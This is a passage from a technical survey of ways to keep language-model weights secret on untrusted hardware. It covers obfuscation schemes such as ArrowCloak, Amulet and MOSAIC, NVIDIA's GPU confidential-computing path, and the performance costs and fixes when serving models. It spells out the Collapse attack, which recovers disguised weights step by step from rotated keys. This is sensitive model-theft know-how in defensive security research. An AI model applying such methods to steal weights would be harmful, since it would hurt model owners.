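| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker can still work out the secret order with 512 masked directions, because the remaining 256 dimensions contain enough information to match the columns. The copy gets worse because the attacker can't separate the masks from the part of each private column that lies in the masked directions. At 512 directions, the copy agrees with the original about as often as a coin toss would, but the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would need to run the layers itself.

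Larger models may not avoid this problem, because masking two-thirds of the dimensions of a square matrix of any size takes a third more arithmetic than the original multiplication. The thief in these tests made no queries to the model. A thief who retrained the copy on a few hundred of the model's answers might do considerably better against 128 or 256 masked directions.

### Combining the disguises

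Designers could also combine several techniques. Zhou and colleagues found that they could write the core disguise of seven published systems using four operations: reordering columns (Π), scaling columns (D), adding noise to a few weights (S), and adding low-rank noise (L), which shifts all the columns along a small set of shared directions. They also proved that any affordable combination of these operations, however long, reduces to

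W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

They then attacked this general form. Their method, Collapse, takes advantage of key changes. If the enclave keeps W and S but regularly replaces L, D and Π, the attacker can collect several disguised versions of the same private matrix. Against low-rank noise, Collapse needs four:

1. The attacker takes, for example, 32 columns from one version and 32 from another. If the noise has rank 2 and both sets come from the same private columns, all 64 together span only 36 dimensions. If the sets differ, they span more. By swapping columns and repeating the test, the attacker lines up the versions.
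2. Different groups of columns share only the directions of the low-rank noise. The attacker finds these directions and uses the four versions to remove the noise.
3. The attacker matches the cleaned columns to the public checkpoint by direction. Entries that deviate strongly from the checkpoint are probably the sparse noise, so the attacker replaces them with public values. The attacker then estimates the scales and fine-tunes the model on at most 1% of the training data.

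Each key change here gives attackers another disguised version of the same weights, even though changing the keys was supposed to stop them from accumulating evidence about one disguise.

In the same tests, copies of models protected with ArrowCloak averaged 90.3% accuracy. LoRO, a 2025 scheme that uses low-rank noise, protected models no better, with copies averaging 90.6%. Combining all four operations reduced the copies' accuracy only to 90.0%, compared with 91.1% for a thief with the plaintext weights. Zhou and colleagues tested the disguises rather than complete systems, and ran each accuracy test with a single random seed. They did not test SOTER, although its scaling belongs to the same family.

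Their own proposal adds two operations. One makes each disguised column a mixture of two private columns, so it no longer points in the direction of either. The other mixes the rows, and the enclave compensates by mixing the input in the opposite way. Reversing a mixture takes two rounds of reordering and scaling, so the total time was close to ArrowCloak's. The accuracy of copies stolen with Collapse fell to 62.2% on average, about what a thief would get by ignoring the disguised weights.

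Zhou and colleagues do not claim general security, because they used Collapse without adapting it to the new operations. ArrowCloak also performed well against ArrowMatch, the attack it was designed to stop, but two attacks had broken it by September 2026.

### Amulet: disguising the whole computation

All the schemes so far need a fast way to undo the disguise at every protected layer. *Amulet* avoids this by keeping the data disguised from the first layer to the last. The enclave disguises the weights once, before any queries arrive. During inference, the enclave masks the input, the GPU runs the whole network by itself, and the enclave unmasks the result.

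For a linear layer, Amulet uses masks on both sides. It turns the input X into PXQ, where P and Q are secret random matrices. If the GPU holds the weights as Q⁻¹WR, where R is another secret matrix, it computes

(PXQ)(Q⁻¹WR) = P(XW)R

The inner masks cancel, and the result is still disguised when it goes to the next step. The enclave can use dense random matrices because it applies them to the weights in advance. Non-linear functions are harder to handle because applying one to a mixture of values doesn't generally give the same mixture of its outputs. Amulet places the inputs to these functions in a matrix, processes it in disguised form, and then reduces the result to the inputs' original shape.

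In tests on models from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, inference with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as with an unprotected model. It was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave and about 2.2 times faster than the best earlier obfuscation scheme. Most of the overhead presumably comes from extra computation on the GPU. If each generated token counts as one inference, Amulet needs two visits to the enclave per token, compared with 128 round trips in the Llama-3-8B example.

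Amulet claims an information-theoretic proof that the disguised model leaks nothing about the original weights, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. That is a strong claim for masks whose entries are ordinary numbers between −1 and 1, the kind of bounded noise that Slalom avoids. The input mask may also be exposed. The customer chooses the inputs and sees their masked versions, so if P and Q stay the same across queries, the customer can work out how the enclave masks an input. That alone wouldn't reveal the weights, but it would remove one of the secrets protecting them. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested Amulet.

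### MOSAIC: masks that rest on a hard problem

LWE can support a disguise if the designer builds the mask from it directly. For example, the designer can add low-rank noise and small random errors to the weights, using modular arithmetic. With suitable parameters, the sum looks random to anyone who can't solve LWE, so an attacker sees no low-rank pattern to remove. The enclave can subtract the low-rank part with little computation, but the small errors remain in the result. In a related problem, Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), errors affect only a few entries, so the enclave can correct them.

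MOSAIC, which Chiang and colleagues released in July 2026, relies on LWE and LPN for its security, according to a summary by the cryptography firm zkSecurity. It runs Transformers with about 70 billion weights. Liu and colleagues report that Chiang's team criticises ArrowCloak's argument from LWE in an appendix. Chiang's team observed that replacing the fine-tuning changes with fresh random noise produces noticeably different results, so the changes can't serve as LWE's random errors.

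According to the same summary, MOSAIC's accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval is close to that of ordinary 16-bit inference. A reader objected in a comment that small errors may not show up on a single benchmark and could matter more over long answers. That seems a fair concern about any scheme that leaves noise in its results.

*Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing system, independently timed MOSAIC's code in its faster mode on one trusted and three untrusted H200s, which are NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The masked weights took up about 290 GB, roughly twice the 140 GB that a 70-billion-weight model needs at two bytes per weight. For each generated token, the untrusted GPUs took 479 milliseconds and the trusted side took 43. If they work in turn, each token takes 522 milliseconds, well above the 200 milliseconds that Chrapek and colleagues set as a target for comfortable reading.

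*Maverick* generated text 10 to 12 times faster with one untrusted GPU, but its times exclude the time spent preparing its masks, and the two systems offer different guarantees. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues attacked MOSAIC's masks. MOSAIC's foundation is more credible than ArrowCloak's, but its test used a data-centre GPU on the trusted side as well. Das and colleagues put unprotected inference for a 70-billion-weight model at tens of milliseconds per token on a machine with GPUs. MOSAIC's trusted GPU may therefore spend about as long on its small share of the work as an ordinary server spends on the whole model.

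## Extending the protected zone to the GPU: how the encrypted path works

Masks and disguises are needed only because the GPU is outside the protected zone. If the GPU can keep the machine's owner out, it can hold all the weights in plaintext and run every layer without returning to the CPU. Then only the link between the two chips needs encryption.

Researchers designed such GPUs before anyone sold one. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives instructions from the CPU, so that programs could submit commands and copy data securely. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) notes that Graviton's designers could test it only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary. Telekine (2020) put a remote interface in front of a protected GPU so that a program running elsewhere could send it work.

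NVIDIA then built GPU-CC into its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published only high-level descriptions of how the mode works. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the rest on an H100 by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from the closed ones and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

### Preparing the GPU

GPU-CC needs a confidential VM on the CPU side. Before the VM sends any weights, it has to establish that it is talking to a genuine GPU in the right state:

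1. An administrator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. As the GPU starts, small security processors on the chip check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the VM, opens a session with the GPU using a standard protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). The two sides agree on a master secret and derive separate keys from it for each kind of traffic. An H100 has 44 of these keys, including 32 for bulk copies.
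3. A checking program in the VM requests an attestation report. The GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. The report contains 64 records with hashes of the firmware and configuration.
4. The program traces the signature back to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It also compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. If everything matches, the VM can set the GPU to its ready state.

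The program uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver can't supply a false one. A model owner can make these checks part of the VM's approved software. The key server then releases the weights only to a VM that won't load them onto an unverified GPU.

### Moving a weight matrix to the GPU

W_down, the 112 MB matrix from the earlier Llama-3-8B examples, reaches the GPU in four steps:

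1. The VM reads the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them in its private memory. The CPU's memory controller encrypts everything in that memory with the VM's own key, so the host still can't read them.
2. The GPU can't read the private memory either. The VM therefore encrypts W_down again, with a session key that it shares with the GPU. It uses AES-GCM, a standard cipher that adds a tag to each message so that the receiver can detect changes. This encryption runs in software on the CPU.
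3. The VM puts the encrypted data in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the GPU can read. The host can read it too but doesn't have the key.
4. One of the GPU's copy engines, which move data in and out of its memory, fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the bus that connects the chips. It checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes it to a protected region of the GPU's memory.

Both sides also advance a counter with each message. If the host records an encrypted message and sends it again later, the counter no longer matches and the GPU rejects it.

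Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this path because the bulk copies run inside the closed driver for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs. Yang, Sonji and Jog describe the same steps on an H100 under TDX in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at Confidential.ai, a seller of confidential computing, provide direct evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. When they copied data from a GPU to the CPU, they observed the driver calling OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, about once every 517 KB, the size of the bounce buffer. If copies to the GPU use the same size, W_down crosses in about 230 pieces.

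### Why computing on the GPU costs almost nothing

Once the weights arrive, the GPU computes with them in plaintext. Access rules, rather than encryption, keep the host from reading them.

Normally, an administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory over PCIe. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks access to the protected memory region and most registers. Gu and colleagues tested whether the firewall blocks register access by reading all 16 MB of the H100's register space, four bytes at a time. The share of reads that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% with the mode off to 0.02% with it on, and nearly all the other reads with it on returned zero. That still left 1,042 readable locations, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what those locations contain.

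To prevent leaks, the GPU blocks a compute engine from accessing any memory outside the protected region once the engine has accessed that region. A copy engine may move data out, but must encrypt it first. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a similar restriction for protected video, where an engine that reads from the protected area faults if it tries to write elsewhere.

Sources disagree on whether the GPU also encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but Gu and colleagues found that data there must be in plaintext for the GPU to process it, and Yang and colleagues state that the H100's memory is not encrypted. NVIDIA describes the H100's encryption as applying to transfers, with the system encrypting and signing commands and programs before they go over the bus. Asad and Grunseid's own list of the boundaries that the mode encrypts also omits GPU memory,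 and they did not test any security property. The evidence is therefore strong that the H100 restricts access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it. Yin and Wang describe the newer Blackwell generation the same way, though they rely on Gu and colleagues' study of the H100.

NVIDIA leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted on the assumption that it is hard for an attacker to reach. Ordinary server memory sits in removable modules, so the CPU encrypts what it stores there. The GPU's memory chips are stacked inside the same package as the processor, with connections so small that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the package and probe them.

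Confidential mode therefore hardly slows the GPU's own work. Yin and Wang, who work at Phala, another seller of confidential computing, found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.038 seconds instead of 7.029. A memory test ran 9% slower, and they don't explain why. On the H100, Yang and colleagues found that GPU programs took 0.48% longer on average. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use on the B200. Confidential mode reserves about 700 MB of the B200's 183 GB of memory.

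The big exception is programs that use unified memory, where the GPU fetches pages from the CPU's memory when it needs them. Unified memory made the programs in Yang and colleagues' tests about 5 times slower even without protection. In confidential mode, every page has to go through the encrypted path during the computation, and the average slowdown was 189 times. A model owner should therefore make sure the whole model fits in GPU memory.

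### How fast data crosses

Copies between the chips are much slower than usual. Yin and Wang measured the following on the B300, mostly in single runs:

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, trillion operations per second | 1,574 | 1,570 | 0.998 |
| Copies to the GPU, one context | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 0.20 |
| Copies from the GPU, one context | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | 0.21 |
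| Copies to the GPU, best with several processes | 55.6 GB/s | 34.2 GB/s | 0.62 |
| Copies from the GPU, best with several processes | 57.4 GB/s | 40.0 GB/s | 0.70 |

At the encrypted path's 11.3 GB/s, W_down takes about 10 milliseconds to reach the GPU instead of 2, and all 16 GB of Llama-3-8B take 1.4 seconds instead of 0.3. This transfer happens only once, when the model loads, because the weights then stay on the GPU.

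Encryption on the CPU explains most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for large copies on the B200, with encryption using about 77% of one CPU core, which could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s. On Yang and colleagues' server, one core encrypted 3.36 GB/s and copies reached 3.03 GB/s. When Yin and Wang turned off the CPU's special encryption instructions, the combined speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s.

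Pinned memory no longer speeds up copies, because the GPU can't reach the VM's private memory. Yang and colleagues found that copies from pinned and ordinary memory ran at nearly the same speed.

GPU software usually speeds up copying with streams, separate queues whose work can overlap, but in confidential mode they bring no gain. On another Blackwell card, the RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang found that copies in one context stayed at about 5 GB/s however many streams they used. Copies meant to run in the background also block the program until they finish, so the CPU can't prepare the next step during the copy.

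On the same card, adding contexts raised total speed from about 5 GB/s with one to about 35 GB/s with 24. Asad and Grunseid tested extra threads in a single context, and going from one thread to 16 cut their speed from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. This result is compatible with Yin and Wang's, but Asad and Grunseid's conclusion that encrypted copying speeds up only if the work is spread over more GPUs is too broad. However, creating eight contexts took 5.2 seconds in Yin and Wang's tests, and NVIDIA limits the number of contexts because the GPU has few secure copy channels.

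Asad and Grunseid also report a second speed for copies to the B200, 3.5 GB/s compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection, and don't explain why it differs from their 10 GB/s. Different software could be the cause. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later because older versions encrypt more slowly. Yin and Wang's results for one context on the RTX Pro 6000 also varied between test programs, from about 5 GB/s to more than 11 GB/s. The 10 GB/s figure is the better guide because Asad and Grunseid show how speed rose with the size of the copy, and because it is close to the B300 result. But an owner with poorly configured software might well get a third of that speed.

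### Launching a program on the GPU

The CPU also has to launch the programs that run on the GPU, which are called kernels. Each matrix multiplication in a model typically needs at least one. To launch a kernel, the CPU specifies its arguments, such as the addresses of the matrices, and how to divide the work. It then adds a command to a queue and signals the GPU.

In ordinary use, the CPU writes all of this over PCIe in plaintext. In confidential mode, the host could read the commands or replace them, so they need protection as well. The CUDA driver is closed, and Gu and colleagues could only infer how it launches kernels. They could, however, follow a similar process in the open-source driver for unified memory:

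1. At start-up, the driver sends signed set-up commands to a security processor on the GPU called SEC2. SEC2 checks the signatures and creates 16 launch channels, whose queues lie in protected GPU memory, out of the host's reach.
2. For each job, the driver encrypts the job's commands and a short instruction to run them, and puts both in a bounce buffer.
3. A fixed command, already waiting in the launch channel, fetches the instruction and decrypts it into protected memory.
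4. The instruction decrypts the job's commands and starts the job.
5. When the job finishes, the GPU writes an encrypted completion signal to shared memory, where the driver looks for it.

A kernel launch probably works in much the same way, with SEC2 fetching and decrypting the arguments and settings. One small command therefore triggers several encryption and checking steps. The contents are protected, but Gu and colleagues found that some bookkeeping data, such as the positions of entries in certain queues, remains visible to the host.

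On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that submitting a kernel took 15.7 microseconds (µs) in confidential mode and 3.45 µs without it, so confidential mode added about 12 µs per submission. Waiting for the GPU to finish took almost no extra time. When the GPU was part of a protected group of eight, the figure was about 31 µs per launch.

They attribute the delay to the encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor, the chip's main control unit. This is doubtful because Gu and colleagues found that this processor communicates only with the operating system's part of the driver, while CUDA manages kernel launches itself, using keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. The measured delay is the same whichever explanation is right, but an engineer who wants to shorten it would need to know the cause.

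Yang and colleagues found a smaller relative increase on the H100, where launches took 1.42 times as long on average. They timed complete applications, in which the first launch of each kernel is slow even without protection.

### Many launches or one

Twelve microseconds matter only when a program launches many kernels. Asad and Grunseid built an artificial decode step with 36 layers and 181 launches, and timed it on the B200:

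| Launch method | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Each kernel separately | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms |
| All kernels as one recorded graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms |

A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of kernels that the CPU can start with a single command. Using one cuts the slowdown from 141% to 4%, which confirms that the extra time is spent launching kernels rather than running them.

Asad and Grunseid estimate the extra time for a decode step as 12 µs per submission. For 181 submissions, that gives 2.2 ms, but the measured difference was 3.7 ms, or about 20 µs per submission. Their rule is useful as a rough lower estimate.

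With a graph, confidential mode adds far less time than partitioned inference because the activations stay on the GPU between layers. In the earlier Llama-3-8B example, partitioned inference spent about 5 milliseconds per token on crossings alone. The extra 0.09 milliseconds for confidential mode with a graph includes encrypting the result that returns to the CPU at each step.

### Why the published fixed costs differ

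The two Blackwell studies report fixed overheads for small copies that differ by a factor of up to 100, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 µs | CPU time to set up encryption for a small copy | B200 |
| About 32 µs | A complete 4 KB copy, calculated from its reported speed | B200 |
| About 40 µs | A complete 32-byte copy from the GPU | B300 |
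| About 330 µs | Set-up for a copy to the GPU through the bounce buffer | B300 |

Asad and Grunseid's figure of 3 to 6 µs covers only encryption, which is a small part of the 30 to 40 µs that a small copy takes. They report that 4 KB copies ran at 0.13 GB/s, or about 32 µs each, and 64 KB copies took about 35 µs. Yin and Wang report a similar time of 40 µs, of which 17 µs would be needed without protection.

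Yin and Wang describe the 330 µs as a delay on every copy to the GPU, but they inferred it from timings inside the VM and did not trace the driver. Their data suggest that it can't apply to every copy. When they profiled software serving a language model, copies into memory the program had already reserved averaged 31 µs, while copies that needed newly reserved memory averaged about 1,390 µs.

Preparing new shared memory may explain the slow copies. Yang and colleagues recorded the function calls behind a kernel launch and found that in confidential mode the driver sometimes has to allocate a bounce buffer and convert private memory into shared memory. This requires calls out of the VM to the host, which are slow under TDX. But this explanation is incomplete, because Yin and Wang tried reusing the reserved memory and the software didn't get faster.

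Better measurements are difficult because confidential mode disables NVIDIA's kernel profiler and fine-grained timers, which could leak secrets. For planning, a reasonable estimate is that a small copy through an existing buffer takes 30 to 40 µs. Software that sets up new buffers at every step can be far slower.

### A direct path without the bounce buffer

Chip makers plan to let the GPU read the VM's private memory directly. This approach, called trusted I/O or TEE-IO, relies on three standards. SPDM, which GPU-CC already uses, authenticates the device. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) sets the rules for attaching a device to a confidential VM and removing it. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO.

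As Gu and colleagues describe it, attaching a GPU would work like this:

1. A trusted security manager on the CPU side contacts its counterpart inside the GPU. It checks the GPU's identity and firmware.
2. The manager passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
3. If the VM accepts, the CPU allows the GPU to read and write the VM's private memory. The IOMMU, a unit that controls which memory each device can reach, enforces the limits.
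4. The chips encrypt the traffic as it crosses PCIe. Under TDX Connect, each trusted packet carries a mark that distinguishes it from ordinary traffic.

W_down would then go straight from the VM's private memory to the GPU. The CPU would no longer have to encrypt it in software or copy it to a bounce buffer, which would remove the main limit on bandwidth. Small copies and kernel launches should also have less overhead, because the GPU could fetch commands from private memory. How much less is uncertain until somebody measures a working system.

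The direct path needs support in the CPU, the GPU, the operating system and the drivers, and that support has not arrived all at once. NVIDIA's whitepaper on Hopper and Blackwell covers both bounce buffers and direct access. But NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list the single-GPU mode for Hopper, the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000 only "with a Bounce Buffer" (NVIDIA, 2025). According to Gu and colleagues, this was still true of driver version 590. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow in later versions.

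Asad and Grunseid's server ran a newer Linux version than that and still used bounce buffers. In their paper, dated June 2026 and posted in August, they write that hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet shipping on their system. A company that deploys a model in late 2026 should therefore plan for the bounce buffer unless its supplier can demonstrate the direct path on the company's exact combination of CPU, GPU and driver.

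### Other server accelerators

These measurements apply only to NVIDIA's GPUs. Researchers have designed similar protection for other chips, including several NPUs and Graphcore's IPU, an AI processor. Gu and colleagues note that such designs are often easier to build than those for GPUs because researchers have more freedom to change the hardware.

A confidential VM on the host covers only the CPU side, so it is not enough to show that weights are protected on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's Instinct GPUs. A model owner would also need to confirm that the accelerator blocks the host from accessing its memory, proves its identity and firmware through attestation, and receives data and commands over an encrypted link. If any of these is missing, whoever controls the machine may be able to read the weights on the accelerator or on their way to it.

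## What the encrypted path costs when serving language models, and what recovers it

A confidential GPU keeps the weights in its own memory and multiplies matrices at almost full speed, so a language model should lose little speed in confidential mode, and early tests showed roughly that. In newer tests, with faster GPUs and different serving software, the results range from a 1% loss of throughput to more than twice the delay. The difference depends mostly on how often data has to pass between the CPU and the GPU.

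### Hopper, then and now

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested three models with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. They reported a loss below 7% for most queries. The table gives their results for one request at a time on an H100. The last column is calculated from the measured speeds.

| Model | Mode off | Mode on | Extra time per token |
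|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 132.4 tokens/s | 123.3 tokens/s | 0.56 ms |
| Phi-3-14B | 69.8 tokens/s | 66.6 tokens/s | 0.69 ms |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 2.48 tokens/s | 2.48 tokens/s | about 0 |

Confidential mode added a similar amount of time per token to the two smaller models, so the slower one lost a smaller percentage of its speed. The 70B model's result offers less reassurance because that model took about 400 milliseconds per token, twice the reading-speed target that Chrapek and colleagues used, and an extra half-millisecond would hardly be noticeable. The wait for the first token grew more than the time per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 19%, from 24.2 to 28.8 milliseconds.

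*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, from July 2026, found larger losses on a rented Google Cloud machine. Total throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and by 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 994 to 820. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.

The average wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%, but requests spent most of that wait in a queue. Even with confidential mode off, Mistral-7B took 280 seconds to produce a first token. It then generated text for 35 seconds at 28.5 tokens per second, so a typical answer was about 1,000 tokens long. Keeping up with the ten requests that arrived every second would have required about 10,000 tokens per second, roughly seven times what the GPU could produce. The extra delay could be quite different in a service with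 enough GPUs.

In a second test, the researchers kept the number of simultaneous requests constant. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 without it. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They didn't measure where the time went, so it is unclear why the losses were so much larger than in 2024.

### Six workloads on one GPU

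Yin and Wang ran a wider range of workloads on a single B300:

| Workload | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, dense | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13% |
| Gemma-4-31B, dense | 2,357 tokens/s | 2,022 tokens/s | −14% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mixture of experts | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | −25% |
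| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, mixture of experts | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −28% |
| Restoring a KV cache, Qwen2.5-3B | 405 ms to first token | 935 ms | +131% |

The 1.1% figure comes from a test that limited how fast requests arrived. The GPU had spare capacity, so it could answer nearly all of them despite the delays. The other rows are more useful for deciding how many GPUs to buy.

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward modules, called experts, so it does less arithmetic per token and each step is shorter. Choosing the experts also adds small transfers between the CPU and the GPU. Both effects make the delay added by the encrypted path a larger share of the step.

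The loss varies between tests, even for the same model. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13%, 21%, 22% and 26% for Qwen3.6-27B on the B300. The 26% comes from a profile of steady running, while the 13% includes start-up, when confidential mode matters less. GLM-4.7-Flash became 1.3 to 2.4 times slower, and slowed most when serving one user with speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them.

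### Why faster GPUs lose more

Suppose confidential mode adds 2 milliseconds to each decode step. A GPU that needs 20 milliseconds per step loses 9% of its throughput, while one that needs 5 milliseconds loses 29%. Newer GPUs compute faster, but the CPU still has to encrypt the traffic and set up each transfer.

Yin and Wang's results fit this pattern. The same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The penalty for restoring a KV cache rose from 43% to 131%, although the B300 was still faster in absolute terms. The B300 also needed a newer version of vLLM, so the comparison isn't perfect. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar trend within the Hopper generation. Under full load, an H200 answered 70% more Llama-3.1-8B requests than an H100, but it lost 7.6%, compared with 3.2% on the H100.

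### How confidential mode stops copies from overlapping

A server generates text for many users in steps, one token per user at a time:

1. The CPU decides which requests to include and sends the GPU small arrays that describe them.
2. The GPU runs the model and picks the next token for each request.
3. The GPU returns the tokens, about 512 bytes for 128 requests. The CPU checks which answers are complete and passes the new text on.

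If these stages ran in turn, the GPU would be idle while the CPU worked. Serving programs therefore copy data in the background. Each copy request returns immediately, so the CPU can prepare the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one. This technique is known as asynchronous scheduling in vLLM and overlap scheduling in SGLang, another popular serving program.

In confidential mode, the call that requests a copy also does the encryption or decryption, and it returns only when that work is done. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on an H100, a request to copy 32 MB to the GPU normally returned after 1.4 microseconds, but took 5.3 milliseconds in confidential mode. The CPU can't start decrypting output tokens until the GPU has produced them, so it waits for the GPU to finish its step, and the GPU then waits for the CPU to prepare the next one.

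Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on a B200 with SGLang as shipped. Qwen3-8B lost 34% of its throughput with 16 or 32 simultaneous requests and 39% with 64, where it fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and it drew 543 watts instead of 687 because it spent more time waiting.

They also tested Nemotron-3-Super-120B, whose design doesn't allow SGLang to overlap steps in either mode. This model lost only 1.7 to 2.8%. Its steps are longer, so any delay is a smaller percentage, but the delay was also much smaller, as confidential mode added about 0.35 milliseconds per step to Nemotron and 2.8 to Qwen3-8B with 64 requests. Most of Qwen3-8B's loss therefore probably came from losing the overlap.

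### Recording the whole step

CUDA graphs reduce the other main delay, the time spent launching kernels. In the artificial decode step from the previous section, a single graph cut the time in confidential mode from 2.41 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

Real servers usually gain less from graphs. vLLM, for example, splits its graph at every attention layer and launches the pieces separately. When Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM with eight requests, confidential mode reduced throughput from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second with graphs, and from 246 to 127 without them. Graphs are clearly worth using, since they made this model several times faster in both modes, but even with them, confidential mode reduced throughput by a third.

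Recording more of the work in graphs doesn't always remedy the slowdown from confidential mode either. For Nemotron with 16 requests, extending graphs to prompt processing cut the wait for the first token by about two-thirds, but the saving was the same with confidential mode on or off, and decoding speed barely changed.

### Changing who waits

Since overlapping no longer works, an operator can simply turn it off. In vLLM this takes one command-line option. Yin and Wang tried it on the B300 with Qwen3.6-27B and 128 simultaneous requests:

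| Scheduling | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous, the default | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Synchronous | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Synchronous scheduling made the confidential server 16% faster, recovering 57% of the speed lost to confidential mode. When both servers ran synchronously, the confidential one was only about 1% slower. Asynchronous scheduling, which is best for an ordinary server, slowed the confidential one because the attempts to overlap work took time and achieved nothing.

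For one of the mixture-of-experts models, the option raised throughput from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second. The remaining penalty was about 5%, which Yin and Wang attributed to the small transfers for choosing experts.

The 57% figure is probably optimistic. In a later series of tests on newly started machines, the option raised throughput from 3,629 to 3,856 tokens per second with 128 requests, recovering only about 22% of the loss, and made no difference with 512 requests. On an H200, the two settings also performed almost the same in confidential mode. Operators lose nothing by trying the option, but they should measure the result.

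A second remedy restores some of the overlap by having a worker thread make the blocking copy call while the main thread prepares and launches the next step. vLLM is written largely in Python, which normally lets only one thread run at a time, but a thread that is waiting for the GPU lets others run. Yin and Wang's version took about 30 lines of code.

| Simultaneous requests | Mode on, default | Mode on, synchronous | Mode on, worker thread | Mode off, default |
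|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,629 tokens/s | 3,856 | 3,942 | 4,653 |
| 512 | 5,026 tokens/s | 5,004 | 5,518 | 6,020 |

With the worker thread, Yin and Wang measured 92% of normal throughput on the server with 512 requests, which closes about half of the gap. Their summary instead says that the thread recovers up to 92% of the gap. They had to return the B300 before they could repeat the test. On an H200, the same idea raised throughput in confidential mode by 6 to 7%.

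Asad and Grunseid report a much better result for a modified SGLang with a similar worker thread and two smaller changes. It no longer requests pinned memory, and it replaces GPU timers that don't work properly in confidential mode. With Qwen2.5-72B and up to 32 requests, the loss was under 1%. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

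This doesn't show that the changes would reduce Qwen3-8B's loss from 39% to under 1%. Qwen2.5-72B is much larger, so it may well have lost less even without the changes, and the paper gives no result for it in confidential mode without them. Another measurement is better evidence: the worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid don't say which model this was, but the times are close to those of Qwen3-8B with 64 requests. They also write that released versions of the serving programs did not yet include the worker thread as standard, so an operator has to check for it.

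### Slow launches or waiting copies

The two Blackwell studies attribute vLLM's slowdown to different causes. Chrapek and colleagues had identified encrypted transfers and slower kernel launches as the main sources of overhead on Hopper, but had not separated their effects.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to launches. In their test with Qwen3.5-9B, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds to each step. They divide this by 12 µs, their figure for the extra time per launch, and get about 185 launches per step, which they say is exactly the number that vLLM's split graphs need. But if the 185 comes from the division, the match is not independent evidence for their explanation. In their artificial decode step, the added delay was closer to 20 µs per launch, which would imply only about 110 launches. Elsewhere, they list the same vLLM result as an example of lost overlap.

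Yin and Wang blame small copies and scheduling. When they profiled Qwen3.6-27B, nearly all the extra time, 1,545 of 1,561 milliseconds, fell in the slow copies into newly reserved memory described in the previous section. vLLM makes six of these per step. Yin and Wang then changed one thing at a time and measured the time per token, which was about 30 milliseconds in confidential mode:

| Change to vLLM | Effect on time per token |
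|---|---|
| Merge two of the small copies | 1.0 ms shorter |
| Reuse the same memory for the copies | 0.7 ms longer |
| Record the whole step as one graph | slightly longer |
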